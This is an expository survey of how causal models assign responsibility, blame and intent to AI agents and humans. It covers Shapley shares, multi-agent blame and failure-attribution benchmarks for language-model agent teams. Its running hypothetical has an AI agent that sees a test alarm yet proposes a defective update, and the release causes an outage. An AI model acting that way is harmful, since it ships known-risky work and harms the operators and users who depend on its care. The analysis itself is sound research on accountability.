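A defective update sets off the alarm. The agent sees the alarm but proposes the release anyway, and the reviewer approves it without seeing the alarm. Either of them could have prevented the outage by refusing, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

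This seems to miss a difference between them, because only the agent had a warning. Chockler and Halpern represent what an agent knows by a list of the situations it considers possible before it acts, with a probability for each. The **degree of blame** is its expected degree of responsibility over those situations:

Σ_s P(s) × (degree of responsibility in situation s).

After an alarm, the probability of a defect is 80/170, or 0.47. If the agent is sure that the reviewer will approve, its proposal has a degree of responsibility of 1 when there is a defect and 0 when there is none. Its degree of blame is therefore 0.47.

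The reviewer's degree of blame depends on what they can infer from the proposal:

| Who decides, and what they know | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, which saw the alarm | 1 | 0.47 |
| Reviewer who treats the proposal as uninformative | 1 | 0.10 |
| Reviewer who is sure that the agent proposes only updates that pass the test | 1 | 0.02 |
| Reviewer who sees the alarm | 1 | 0.47 |

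Showing the reviewer the alarm raises their degree of blame from 0.10 to 0.47, although they perform the same action with the same result. The difference comes entirely from the observation scope. Trusting the agent lowers the degree of blame. A reviewer who believes that only updates that passed the test reach them has a degree of blame of about 0.02, because 20 in 830 such updates would have a defect. This belief excuses the reviewer only if it was reasonable.

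Trusting the reviewer can also reduce the agent's blame. If the agent expected the reviewer to reject half of all proposals at random, its degree of blame would fall to 0.24. A second check can therefore reduce the blame for a careless proposal, even when the check fails.

The degree of blame depends on what someone knew beforehand, so the agent's would still be 0.47 if the update had turned out to be sound. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

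Psychologists also separate responsibility from blame. According to *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), theories of how people judge one another allow mitigating circumstances to reduce blame even when responsibility remains. The formulas treat a human reviewer and an AI agent the same way, but people may not. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reviews conflicting experiments on automated driving. In one, people blamed an automated driver less when it and a human driver both made mistakes, while in another they blamed automated drivers more.

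### Causing an outcome or making it more likely

Degree of blame does not account for what the agent would have lost by acting differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died, but we don't usually blame Bob.

Their **degree of blameworthiness** starts with how much an action a raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative a′:

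δ = max(0, P(outcome | do(a)) − P(outcome | do(a′))).

They then reduce this number if the alternative would have cost more, where c is the cost of an action:

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. N must be larger than the cost of any action, and a larger N makes costs matter less.

For the agent that saw the alarm and expected approval, δ = 0.47 − 0 = 0.47. If holding an update back costs 1 and proposing it costs nothing, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0.42 with N = 10 and 0.24 with N = 2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

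Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees had earlier proposed a different account. They use the legal scholar Richard Wright's definition of a cause as a "necessary element of a sufficient set", or NESS. A NESS cause is one of a set of actual events that together guaranteed the outcome, when the rest of the set would not have guaranteed it. Beckers translates their account into causal models, puts together a second one from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions, and proposes his own:

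| Account | The action must be | The agent must have believed that some other action |
|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees | A NESS cause | Was less likely to cause the outcome |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | An actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition | Made the outcome less likely |
| Beckers | A "counterfactual NESS" cause | Made the outcome less likely, or left it equally likely but was less likely to cause it |

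An action is a counterfactual NESS cause of an outcome if it leads to the outcome through a chain of NESS causes and at least one alternative action would not have led to the outcome through the same chain or part of it. Each shot in the gang example meets this definition, so the followers count as causes too.

The accounts disagree about a case involving a bomb with two switches and three detonators. One detonator goes off if only switch 1 is on, another goes off if only switch 2 is on, and the third goes off whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin who controls switch 2 thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, which guarantees an explosion. His partner leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes.

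The assassin raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, so he is responsible under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition. But he chose the action that was less likely to *cause* the explosion. Turning on switch 2 causes it only if switch 1 is off, which has a probability of 0.4. Leaving switch 2 off would cause it if switch 1 is on, which has a probability of 0.6, because the detonator that needs switch 1 alone would then work. He is therefore not responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition, which Beckers considers clearly the wrong verdict.

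The objection depends on including the detonators in the model. Without them, the only equation is that the bomb explodes if either switch is on. Turning on switch 2 is then certain to cause the explosion and leaving it off can't cause it, so Braham and van Hees's condition gives the right answer. Their framework allows only one such equation, so the case shows that their condition fails in more detailed models, which most real systems would require.

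Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account has trouble with two snipers who shoot a victim at the same moment, each certain that the other will fire. Neither believes that holding fire would make the death less likely, so on their account neither is responsible. On Braham and van Hees's account, both are responsible, because each could have avoided causing the death. Beckers agrees with Braham and van Hees about the snipers and with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner about the bomb. He first considers whether the agent could have made the outcome less likely, and considers the probability of causing it only if the agent could not.

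### Did the agent intend it?

An agent can be to blame for an outcome that it didn't intend. *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives a test for intent based on causal influence diagrams. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

Suppose the agent gains 1 from a release and loses 2 from an outage. If the reviewer is sure to approve, proposing an update after an alarm is worth 1 − 2 × 0.47 = 0.06 on average, and holding it back is worth 0. To test whether the agent intended the outage, suppose holding the update back would have led to an outage in the same cases. Holding back would then be worth −0.94, so the agent would still propose the update. The outage was therefore an unintended side effect. If holding back had instead brought the gain of 1, the agent would have preferred it, so it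 did intend the gain.

This definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also includes side effects that the agent knew were almost certain.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed a similar test, in which the intended outcome is the best result the agent considers possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* identifies a problem with this choice. For a program that earns a reward when people watch videos, the best result may be that the user falls asleep with the app running. The test would count this outcome as intended, even though the program can't influence whether it happens. Under the paper's newer definition, an agent's decision must be an actual cause of any outcome the agent intends, at least according to the agent's own model of the world.

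The answer can also depend on how much detail the model includes. In a variant of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one person and stops before it reaches five others. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the person who diverted the trolley intended only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, but intended the death if a single variable represents both.

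It is harder to say whether an AI system has the mental states that the law associates with intent. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a definition of intent by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, which requires someone to want a result, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A program that learns by trial and error could be said to want whatever earns it a reward, but it is less clear whether it believes anything if it has no model of what its actions do. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids this question by looking at the system's design, and treats an outcome as intentional if the system was built the way it was in order to cause that outcome.

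### Ignorance that is the agent's own fault

If blame depends on what someone knows, people can reduce it by not finding out. Suppose the reviewer could have opened the test report but never did. Their degree of blame is 0.10, compared with 0.47 for a reviewer who read the report and approved anyway.

A common reply is to use the probabilities the person should have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply this to a drunk driver who thinks an accident is unlikely, and to a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings. Chockler and Halpern similarly discuss a doctor who should have checked a patient's blood pressure. If the reviewer should have read the report, their degree of blame is 0.47.

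This reply requires a standard for what people ought to know, which the causal model doesn't supply, and the law has more than one. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts intention-based approaches, which require actual knowledge of the facts, with negligence-based approaches, which require only that the consequences were reasonably foreseeable. Psychological research suggests that duties matter too. In the "Path Model of Blame", which *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* uses, blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether someone had an obligation to prevent it, as the reviewer did with outages, and whether they were able to.

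Another way to model the problem is to treat whether to look as a separate decision. Suppose that the agent proposes every update, and that the reviewer approves everything unless they see an alarm. If the reviewer never looks, 10% of updates cause an outage. If they always look, the only updates that cause an outage are the 2% with defects that the test misses. Choosing not to look therefore raises the probability of an outage by 0.08. This increase is the reviewer's degree of blameworthiness for not looking, before any reduction for the time it takes to read a report. Not looking was also an actual cause of the outage, because a reviewer who had looked that day would have seen the alarm and refused the update.

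The 0.47 comes from judging the reviewer as if they had seen this particular alarm. The 0.08 is much lower because it comes from judging the decision not to look, which they made before they could have known there was an alarm. For most updates, the report would have shown nothing unusual. But over 1,000 updates, a reviewer who never looks allows 80 more outages than one who always does.

Modelling the decision to look at the report also distinguishes a reviewer who chose not to look from one who couldn't. If the company's software hides the report, the reviewer has no decision to make, and the question becomes whether whoever designed the software is responsible. The same applies to an AI agent that never receives the test result.

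Sometimes we have to look at more than one earlier decision to judge blame. A reviewer who didn't read a report might not have known that it existed. We would then have to ask whether this ignorance was also their fault, perhaps because they had skipped the training. The excuse fails if they made an earlier decision with enough knowledge of the risk. Otherwise, the ignorance was not their fault, and the lower degree of blame is appropriate.

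### Responsibility without an alternative

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the idea that people are responsible only if they could have acted otherwise. In the version of his example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, Jones kills Smith with poison while a third man, Black, watches. If Jones had not used the poison, Black would have given him a gun and persuaded him to shoot Smith. Jones could not have prevented the death, yet he seems fully responsible for it.

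The causal part of this puzzle has the same solution as the backup-thrower case. Black did not intervene. If we hold that fixed and remove the poison, Smith survives, so the poisoning is an actual cause of his death. Jones also had an alternative action, since he could have withheld the poison. He could not have brought about a different outcome, but AC2 doesn't require that he could actually have done so.

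Whether Jones is to blame depends on what he believed. If he knew nothing about Black, he thought the poison would determine whether Smith lived, so his degree of blameworthiness is high. If he was certain that Black would succeed, his degree of blameworthiness is 0, even though he intended to kill Smith.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result. They compare Jones to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would put in power anyway. They think it is reasonable to say that this voter isn't to blame for the outcome, as long as the army is certain to succeed. They add that nobody can be certain of this in practice, so some blame will usually remain.

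Other measures don't excuse an agent in this way. Suppose that there is no reviewer, and that a scheduled program releases every update at midnight if the agent has held it back. The agent sees an alarm and releases the update in the morning. The midnight program never runs, and we can hold that fact fixed without changing any variable from its actual value. The agent's degree of responsibility for an outage is therefore still 1, and its degree of blame is still 0.47, even if it knew about the program. Its degree of blameworthiness depends on how sure it was:

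| Agent's confidence that the program would release the update | Degree of blame | Degree of blameworthiness, ignoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.47 | 0 |

Degree of blameworthiness is more useful for deciding what to do, since an agent that can't change the outcome has no reason to try. But it is too lenient for judging past conduct. If two agents each knew the other would release the update, both could argue that they couldn't have changed the outcome, just as the snipers could. Under Beckers's definition, both are responsible if their releases caused the outage, because each could have avoided causing it without making it more likely.

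## How is responsibility divided among several agents?

Suppose that the alarm has sounded, so the probability of a defect is 0.47, and two parties then act carelessly. Their shares of responsibility depend on how their actions combine. When the AI agent needs the reviewer's approval, as before, an outage requires both actions. Now suppose that the company instead runs two agents, either of which can release the update alone. An outage then requires a defect and at least one release. Three measures compare these arrangements:

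| Measure, for each party | Outage needs both actions | Either action is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the probability of an outage if this party alone acts safely | 0.47 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility, if an outage happens | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley share | 0.235 | 0.235 |

If either agent's action is enough to release the update, the outage still happens when only one agent refuses. Each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because one other action has to change before the outage depends on that agent's action.

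The drops in the top row don't divide the risk between the two agents. They add up to 0.94 in one arrangement, twice the actual risk, and to 0 in the other, although the agents together could have removed the whole risk.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed what is now called the Shapley value, a way to share the gains from cooperation. We can apply it to the update by supposing that the two parties switch to safe behaviour one at a time, in random order, and crediting each with the reduction in risk when it switches. If an outage needs both actions, the first party to switch removes the whole 0.47 of risk, and if either action is enough, the last party to switch removes it. Each party is equally likely to switch first or last, so its share is 0.235 in both cases.

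For n parties, let v(S) be the reduction in risk if the group S acts safely and everyone else carries on as before. The share of party i is

Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that does not include i. The shares always add up to the reduction that all the parties could achieve together.

Averaging over the orders doesn't show whether a party could have prevented the outage alone, which matters to a company that wants to prevent the next one. If an outage requires both actions, the company only has to make one party more careful, but if either action can cause an outage by itself, the company has to change both.

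### Blame for a group

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend the degree of blameworthiness from one agent to a group. They compare the probability of the outcome with what it would have been if the group had coordinated, and reduce the difference according to the cost of coordinating. They assign a cost directly to each set of probabilities that coordination could bring about, so that the model doesn't have to include everything the group could have done to coordinate, such as persuading politicians to pass a law.

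They then require the division of a group's blameworthiness to meet three conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the members' shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- **Symmetry:** renaming the members makes no difference.
- **Strong monotonicity:** a member who adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every possible group in one situation as in another has at least as large a share in it.

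Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three.

Their example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. One of the five had thought each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She believed n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would cost another 2,000.

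Pressure from all seven would have made the bill 0.453 more likely to pass. After the reduction for cost, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390. The member's share is 0.073, more than a seventh of the total, because she could also have changed her own vote. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Group | Member |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
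| Pressure adds 3n percentage points instead of 5n | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| The others had a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

With weaker pressure, the group is less to blame, but the member is slightly more to blame because her own vote matters more. Even if she votes yes, she keeps a small share of the blame for not pressuring the others.

The shares add up to the group's total only if we judge everyone by the same beliefs and costs. Friedenberg and Halpern allow these to come either from a particular member or from society's view of what a reasonable person would believe. If we judge each member by their own beliefs, the shares need not add up to any group's total.

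### Agents that act repeatedly

The committee votes once, but many agents act repeatedly and affect one another's later situations. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study agents that share a reward and can all see the full state of their environment. The total to divide is the loss, meaning the difference between the average reward under the best joint policy and under the agents' actual policies. They compare five rules:

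| Rule | An agent's blame | Can the total exceed the loss? | Does the total always equal the loss? | Can better performance raise an agent's blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | What it could gain by changing alone | Yes | No | No |
| Max-efficient rationality | Its part of the largest total that blames no group for more than that group could gain | No | No | Yes |
| Shapley value | What it adds, averaged over all orders | No | Yes | Yes |
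| Banzhaf index | What it adds, averaged equally over all groups of other agents | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average participation | An equal part of what each of its groups could gain, averaged over all groups | No | No, it equals an average over groups | Only if it changes which agents matter |

Average participation divides each group's possible gain only among members who can make a difference. It was proposed as a compromise, after a proof that no rule for assigning blame can do all of the following: treat equivalent agents alike, give no blame to agents who make no difference, divide the whole loss, and guarantee that better performance never raises an agent's blame.

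The Shapley value does not give this guarantee. In a small example, an AI agent makes a mistake that causes a loss of 4. A supervisor who never overrides the agent could do so, which would make the loss 3 whether or not the agent is wrong. Switching to overrides would reduce the loss by 1 if the agent kept making the mistake, but would not reduce it if the agent had already corrected itself. The supervisor's Shapley share is the average of these two reductions, 1 and 0, which is 0.5.

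If the supervisor always overrides, the loss falls to 3, but the supervisor's share rises to 1.5. Stopping the overrides would not reduce the loss while the agent still made the mistake, but would reduce it by 3 once the agent had corrected itself. The supervisor gets more blame for adapting to a flawed partner. Under marginal contribution, the supervisor's blame falls instead, from 1 to 0, and under average participation it falls to 0.5.

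Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where two agents moved one piece across a grid with hazards. One agent could override the other but incurred a penalty for doing so, and it learned when to override from a model of its partner. The researchers varied the model's accuracy. Marginal contribution and average participation assigned the overriding agent the least blame when its model was correct, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

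In another simulation, four agents repeatedly chose the upper of two paths. They would have earned a reward if at least m of them had chosen the lower one. With m = 1, marginal contribution assigned more total blame than the total loss. With m = 2, it assigned none, because no agent could improve the result alone. The Shapley value assigned the same total for every m, while the total under average participation fell as m rose. Average participation also distinguishes the two release arrangements, giving each party 0.235 if an outage needs both actions and 0.078 if either is enough.

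An investigator often has to estimate the agents' policies from records. In the simulations, treating the best estimate as correct typically gave an agent too much blame. The alternative is to give each agent the lowest blame that any plausible policy would imply. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this "Blackstone consistency", after the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The drawback is that the total blame assigned falls as the policies become more uncertain.

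### When one agent reacts to another

A reviewer who sees the AI agent's proposal may react to it, so the reviewer's decision is in the agent's influence scope. The reviewer's policy can be in that scope too. For example, if the agent proposes only sound updates for months, the reviewer may stop reading the test reports, in which case the agent's policy has changed the reviewer's policy.

The other party's predictable reaction can complete or cancel the effect of an action. An agent that is sure the reviewer will approve its proposal can expect the proposal to go out, so it can't use the need for approval as an excuse. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which the reaction cancels the effect. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water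 or wine, and the assassin watches and then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies.

Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is an actual cause of the death, because the victim survives if we hold the poisoning of the wine fixed and move the antidote to the wine. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over whether the victim lived.

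Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore take into account what each agent knew. In their models, each agent sees only part of the situation and acts on an "information state", which contains whatever it uses to decide. Their definition of an actual cause has two steps:

1. Find a set of actions that would have prevented the outcome if they had been different, with no unnecessary actions in the set.
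2. Count an action as part of the cause only if the agent would still have had the same information when it acted. Treat the other actions in the set as background conditions, called "contingencies".

Changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the assassin's action is a cause and the bodyguard's is not.

The same paper changes how to measure responsibility. Suppose an assassin poisons the water on one visit, and would have poisoned it on the next if it were still clean. Saving the victim requires changing what he does on both visits, so a measure based on Chockler and Halpern's gives him a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Without the backup plan, his degree would be 1. To stop agents from reducing their responsibility in this way, the new measure doesn't count an agent's own contingencies, so the assassin gets 1 in both cases. It also averages over the causes that an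 agent took part in, instead of using only the one that gives the highest value.

The researchers tested these definitions on a card game in which two agents play against two opponents, and the team with the higher card total wins a prize each round. For each deck size from four to eight cards, they examined 50 games that the agents failed to win. In at least half of the six-card games, where the agents take 12 actions, two or more actions counted as parts of causes under Halpern's definition but as contingencies under the new one. When the older definitions were corrected, the largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility was between 50% and 112%, depending on the measure. These figures come from the most affected games, so they don't show the typical size of the error.

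Even a simple game's outcome can have many causes. For one five-card game that ended 0–0, the researchers found 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative action and a contingency. Which agent had the larger share of responsibility depended on how much of this list a measure used.

The program tried every possibility to find these causes, and the researchers assumed they knew every policy and outside factor. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces the exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only some of the possibilities. The task is even harder with groups of language-model agents. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that an early error can spread through many exchanges, which can make its origin hard to find.

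### Separating an effect from another agent's reaction

Suppose an AI system recommends treatment C for a patient with sepsis, the clinician accepts it, and the patient dies. A causal model shows that the patient would probably have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. This could be because E is the better treatment, or because the clinician would have rejected E and chosen something else.

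Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate these explanations by comparing three versions of events:

1. In the hypothetical version, the AI recommends E, and the model predicts what the clinician would do from then on.
2. In the actual version, the AI recommends C.
3. In the combined version, the AI takes its actual actions, but the clinician acts as in the hypothetical version.

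The difference in outcome between the combined and actual versions is the "clinician-specific effect", the part of E's effect that passes through the clinician.

An ordinary path-specific effect compares only two versions and can give the wrong answer. Suppose a clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. Treatment E could affect the clinician's later decisions by changing the patient's condition. If we block the treatment's direct effect on the patient, we miss this influence, but if we leave it in, we may find an effect "through the clinician" even when the clinician never overrides the AI.

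The researchers tested their measure on simulated sepsis patients. In each of up to 20 rounds, an AI recommended one of eight treatments and a simulated clinician could override it. They collected 100 failed cases for each level of the clinician's trust in the AI, then looked for cases where changing a single action would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. They found 9,197 such changes, some to the AI's actions and some to the clinician's. At a high trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the changes to the AI's actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Much of the benefit in these cases would have come from the clinician acting differently, so the total effect alone would be a poor guide to how bad the AI's recommendation was.

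Neither observations nor experiments are generally enough to identify an agent-specific effect, so Triantafyllou and colleagues add an assumption called noise monotonicity. It requires that each variable's values can be ordered so that increasing the variable's outside factor never moves its value down the order. In a second simulation, six agents moved up, down or straight ahead through a graph. Small errors in the agents' estimated policies made little difference, but assuming the wrong order for these three moves could cause large errors. The moves have no obvious natural order, so the assumption may be hard to justify in practice. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave for future work how to divide an effect among several causes.

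### Errors by a human and an AI system

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that the Shapley value can give more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. They propose judging an AI system by the standard it ought to meet. In their main example, the AI decides when it is confident and passes the case to a human when it is unsure. They call an error "avoidable" if a human working alone would not have made it, and "inevitable" otherwise:

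| Error | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking a human |
| Inevitable, and the AI asked a human | The human |
| Inevitable, and the AI did not ask | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking a human |

The last row departs from a purely causal account, because asking the human would have made no difference. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin argue that a responsible AI should always consider whether a human could help. Their categories also have a gap. If the AI asks for help but its suggestion misleads a human who would have been right alone, their categories treat the error as avoidable and assign the human no responsibility, however carelessly they trusted the suggestion.

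They applied the scheme to the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays, with a stronger neural network in place of the doctor and a weaker one as the AI. The joint system's F₁ score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.831, compared with 0.896 for the "doctor" alone. The joint system made 158 errors:

- 73 were avoidable.
- 83 were inevitable, and the AI had not asked for help.
- 2 were inevitable, and the AI had asked for help.

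The "doctor" was therefore responsible for only two errors. More than half of the errors assigned to the AI and its designers would have happened even if the AI had asked. No human took part, so the study doesn't show how a real doctor would respond to the AI's suggestions.

In their other case study, GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of school essays. The agreement between the mixed team's scores and the reference scores was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so Qi, Schölkopf and Jin put the degree of blameworthiness at 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. But the reference scores came from human graders, so any disagreement counted against the mixed team, even if GPT-4 had judged an essay better.

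### When only the group could have prevented the outcome

Friedenberg and Halpern developed group blameworthiness for cases like that of 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten overfish, all the fish will die. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die. No single fisherman could have saved the fish by holding back, so each has a degree of blameworthiness close to 0. We can't say they should have known better, because their predictions were correct.

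Each fisherman's degree of responsibility is also small, at 1/91, because ninety others would have to hold back before the outcome depended on any one of the remaining ten. If only ten had overfished, each would have had a degree of 1. By this measure, each person becomes less responsible as more people join in.

Group blameworthiness depends on whether the fishermen could have coordinated. If they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished, the group's blameworthiness could be close to 1. The Shapley value would then give each of them about 0.01, assuming they are all alike. If no two fishermen spoke the same language, coordinating would have been so difficult that the group's blameworthiness would also be close to 0.

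Some philosophers deny that a group's blame can always be divided among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper, who argued in 1968 that collective responsibility is sometimes like the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and can't be divided among them. On this view, the fishermen as a group could be fully to blame even though no individual share is correct.

The two agents that can each release an update alone are in a similar position. After an alarm, neither can prevent an outage if the other is sure to release the update. If they can't communicate, they can't coordinate to prevent it either. The company could have given them a way to communicate, so it may bear responsibility that neither agent does.

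## Can a failure be traced to one AI agent in practice?

The measures of responsibility described so far assume a known causal model. But when a team of language-model agents fails, its developers usually have only a log of messages, tool calls and results, which can run to more than a hundred steps. Researchers have built programs that read or rerun such logs to find the agent and the step that caused the failure, a task they call failure attribution.

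### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed attempts to answer research questions. For 126 of the logs, an algorithm assembled a new team of agents for each question, and these logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

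The benchmark's task is to find the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The correction leaves earlier steps unchanged, and later steps adjust to fit it.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the logs. They divided the logs among themselves, and each recorded which agent was at fault, at which step, and why. They then discussed the cases they were unsure about until they agreed, and checked one another's work. The labels are predictions of what a correction would have done, because the experts did not correct steps and rerun the systems.

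Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the errors in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time was best for naming the step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%.

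Later methods have done much better. The table gives accuracy when the method doesn't know the correct answer to the research question:

| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
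| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| CHIEF, a graph-based method | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| Adaptive influence graph, with Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

The last method, from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), uses one AI agent to turn the log into a graph of who passed what to whom, and another to follow the graph backwards from the failure, checking each link against the log. Better models and better methods have both improved accuracy since 2025. Opus 5 gets 46.4% on the assembled teams by reading the log alone. But Bakish and colleagues raised the accuracy of an older model, Sonnet 4, from 20.6% to 48.4% just by grouping consecutive steps taken by the same agent.

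Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report a further gain in step accuracy of 4.40 percentage points on the assembled teams and 3.45 points, or two of the 58 logs, on Magentic-One.

A method can also score well without using the log's content. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that failed without any error message. On their data, a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents gave up while the goal was still within reach. No single step had ruined these runs, so by convention the label goes on the point where the agent gave up. Of 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) had a step that demonstrably put the goal out of reach, and on these the last-step rule did about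 as well as chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the log's content. Several published systems still clearly beat that rule.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, does not rely on experts' predictions. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's designers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. But inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

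### Rerunning from one step

Researchers can change a step and see what happens, instead of judging what a correction would have done. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) treats a run as an SCM. At each step, the agent's instructions and message history determine the probabilities of its possible actions. A tool then returns a result, and the action and result are added to the history for the next step. At the end, a scoring function rates the outcome between 0 and 1.

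Shah's program can intervene in five ways. It can draw an action again from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to a different model from some step onwards. To find the cause of a failure, it uses the first of these:

1. Keep every step before step k as it was.
2. Let the agent choose again at step k, with exactly the information it had.
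3. Run the system onwards to the end, and repeat this many times.
4. Compare how often the reruns fail with the original failure, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

The difficulty is that running onwards also repeats every later choice, so a harmless early step can seem to matter. Suppose the release company replaces its human reviewer with a second AI agent. After an alarm, the first agent proposes a release 60% of the time, and the reviewer approves half of all proposals. One day a defective update sets off the alarm, both agents let it through, and an outage follows. Rerunning from each step would give these results:

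| Step chosen again | Reruns with an outage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The first agent files a routine status report | 30% | 70 points |
| 2. The first agent proposes the release | 30% | 70 points |
| 3. The reviewer approves it | 50% | 50 points |
| 4. A script installs the update | 100% | None |

The status report has nothing to do with the outage, but rerunning from that step gives both agents another chance to refuse. Shah therefore locates the cause at the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which here is the reviewer's approval. He calls this step the "point of commitment".

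Under Who&When's definition, the first agent made the decisive error, because correcting either the proposal or the approval would have prevented the outage, and the proposal came first. The other rule selects the agent with the last opportunity to prevent the failure, which here is the agent that gave the approval. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give both agents a degree of responsibility of 1.

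Shah tested the program on small artificial models with known answers. In one, only the middle of three steps mattered, and the program found it. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and each went wrong 30% of the time when it was chosen again. Choosing both again reduces the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09, so the total effect is 0.91 and each step should get half of it, or 0.455. The program estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. These tests show that the calculations work on simple models, but not how often the program would find the right step in a long log from real agents.

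### Searching for a repair

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, count a step as responsible if replacing it can turn the failure into a success. A language model receives the step and feedback about the failure, then writes three corrected versions. The step scores 1 if at least one version works and 0 otherwise. The program keeps the working version that changes the fewest words.

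CausalFlow found a repair for 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. The rate ranged from 21.9% for difficult web searches to 52.4% for school mathematics. But the program reran the later steps only for Python programming tasks, where it could execute the code. For the other three sets of tasks, a model predicted whether the repair would work, so 354 of the 555 repairs depend on predictions.

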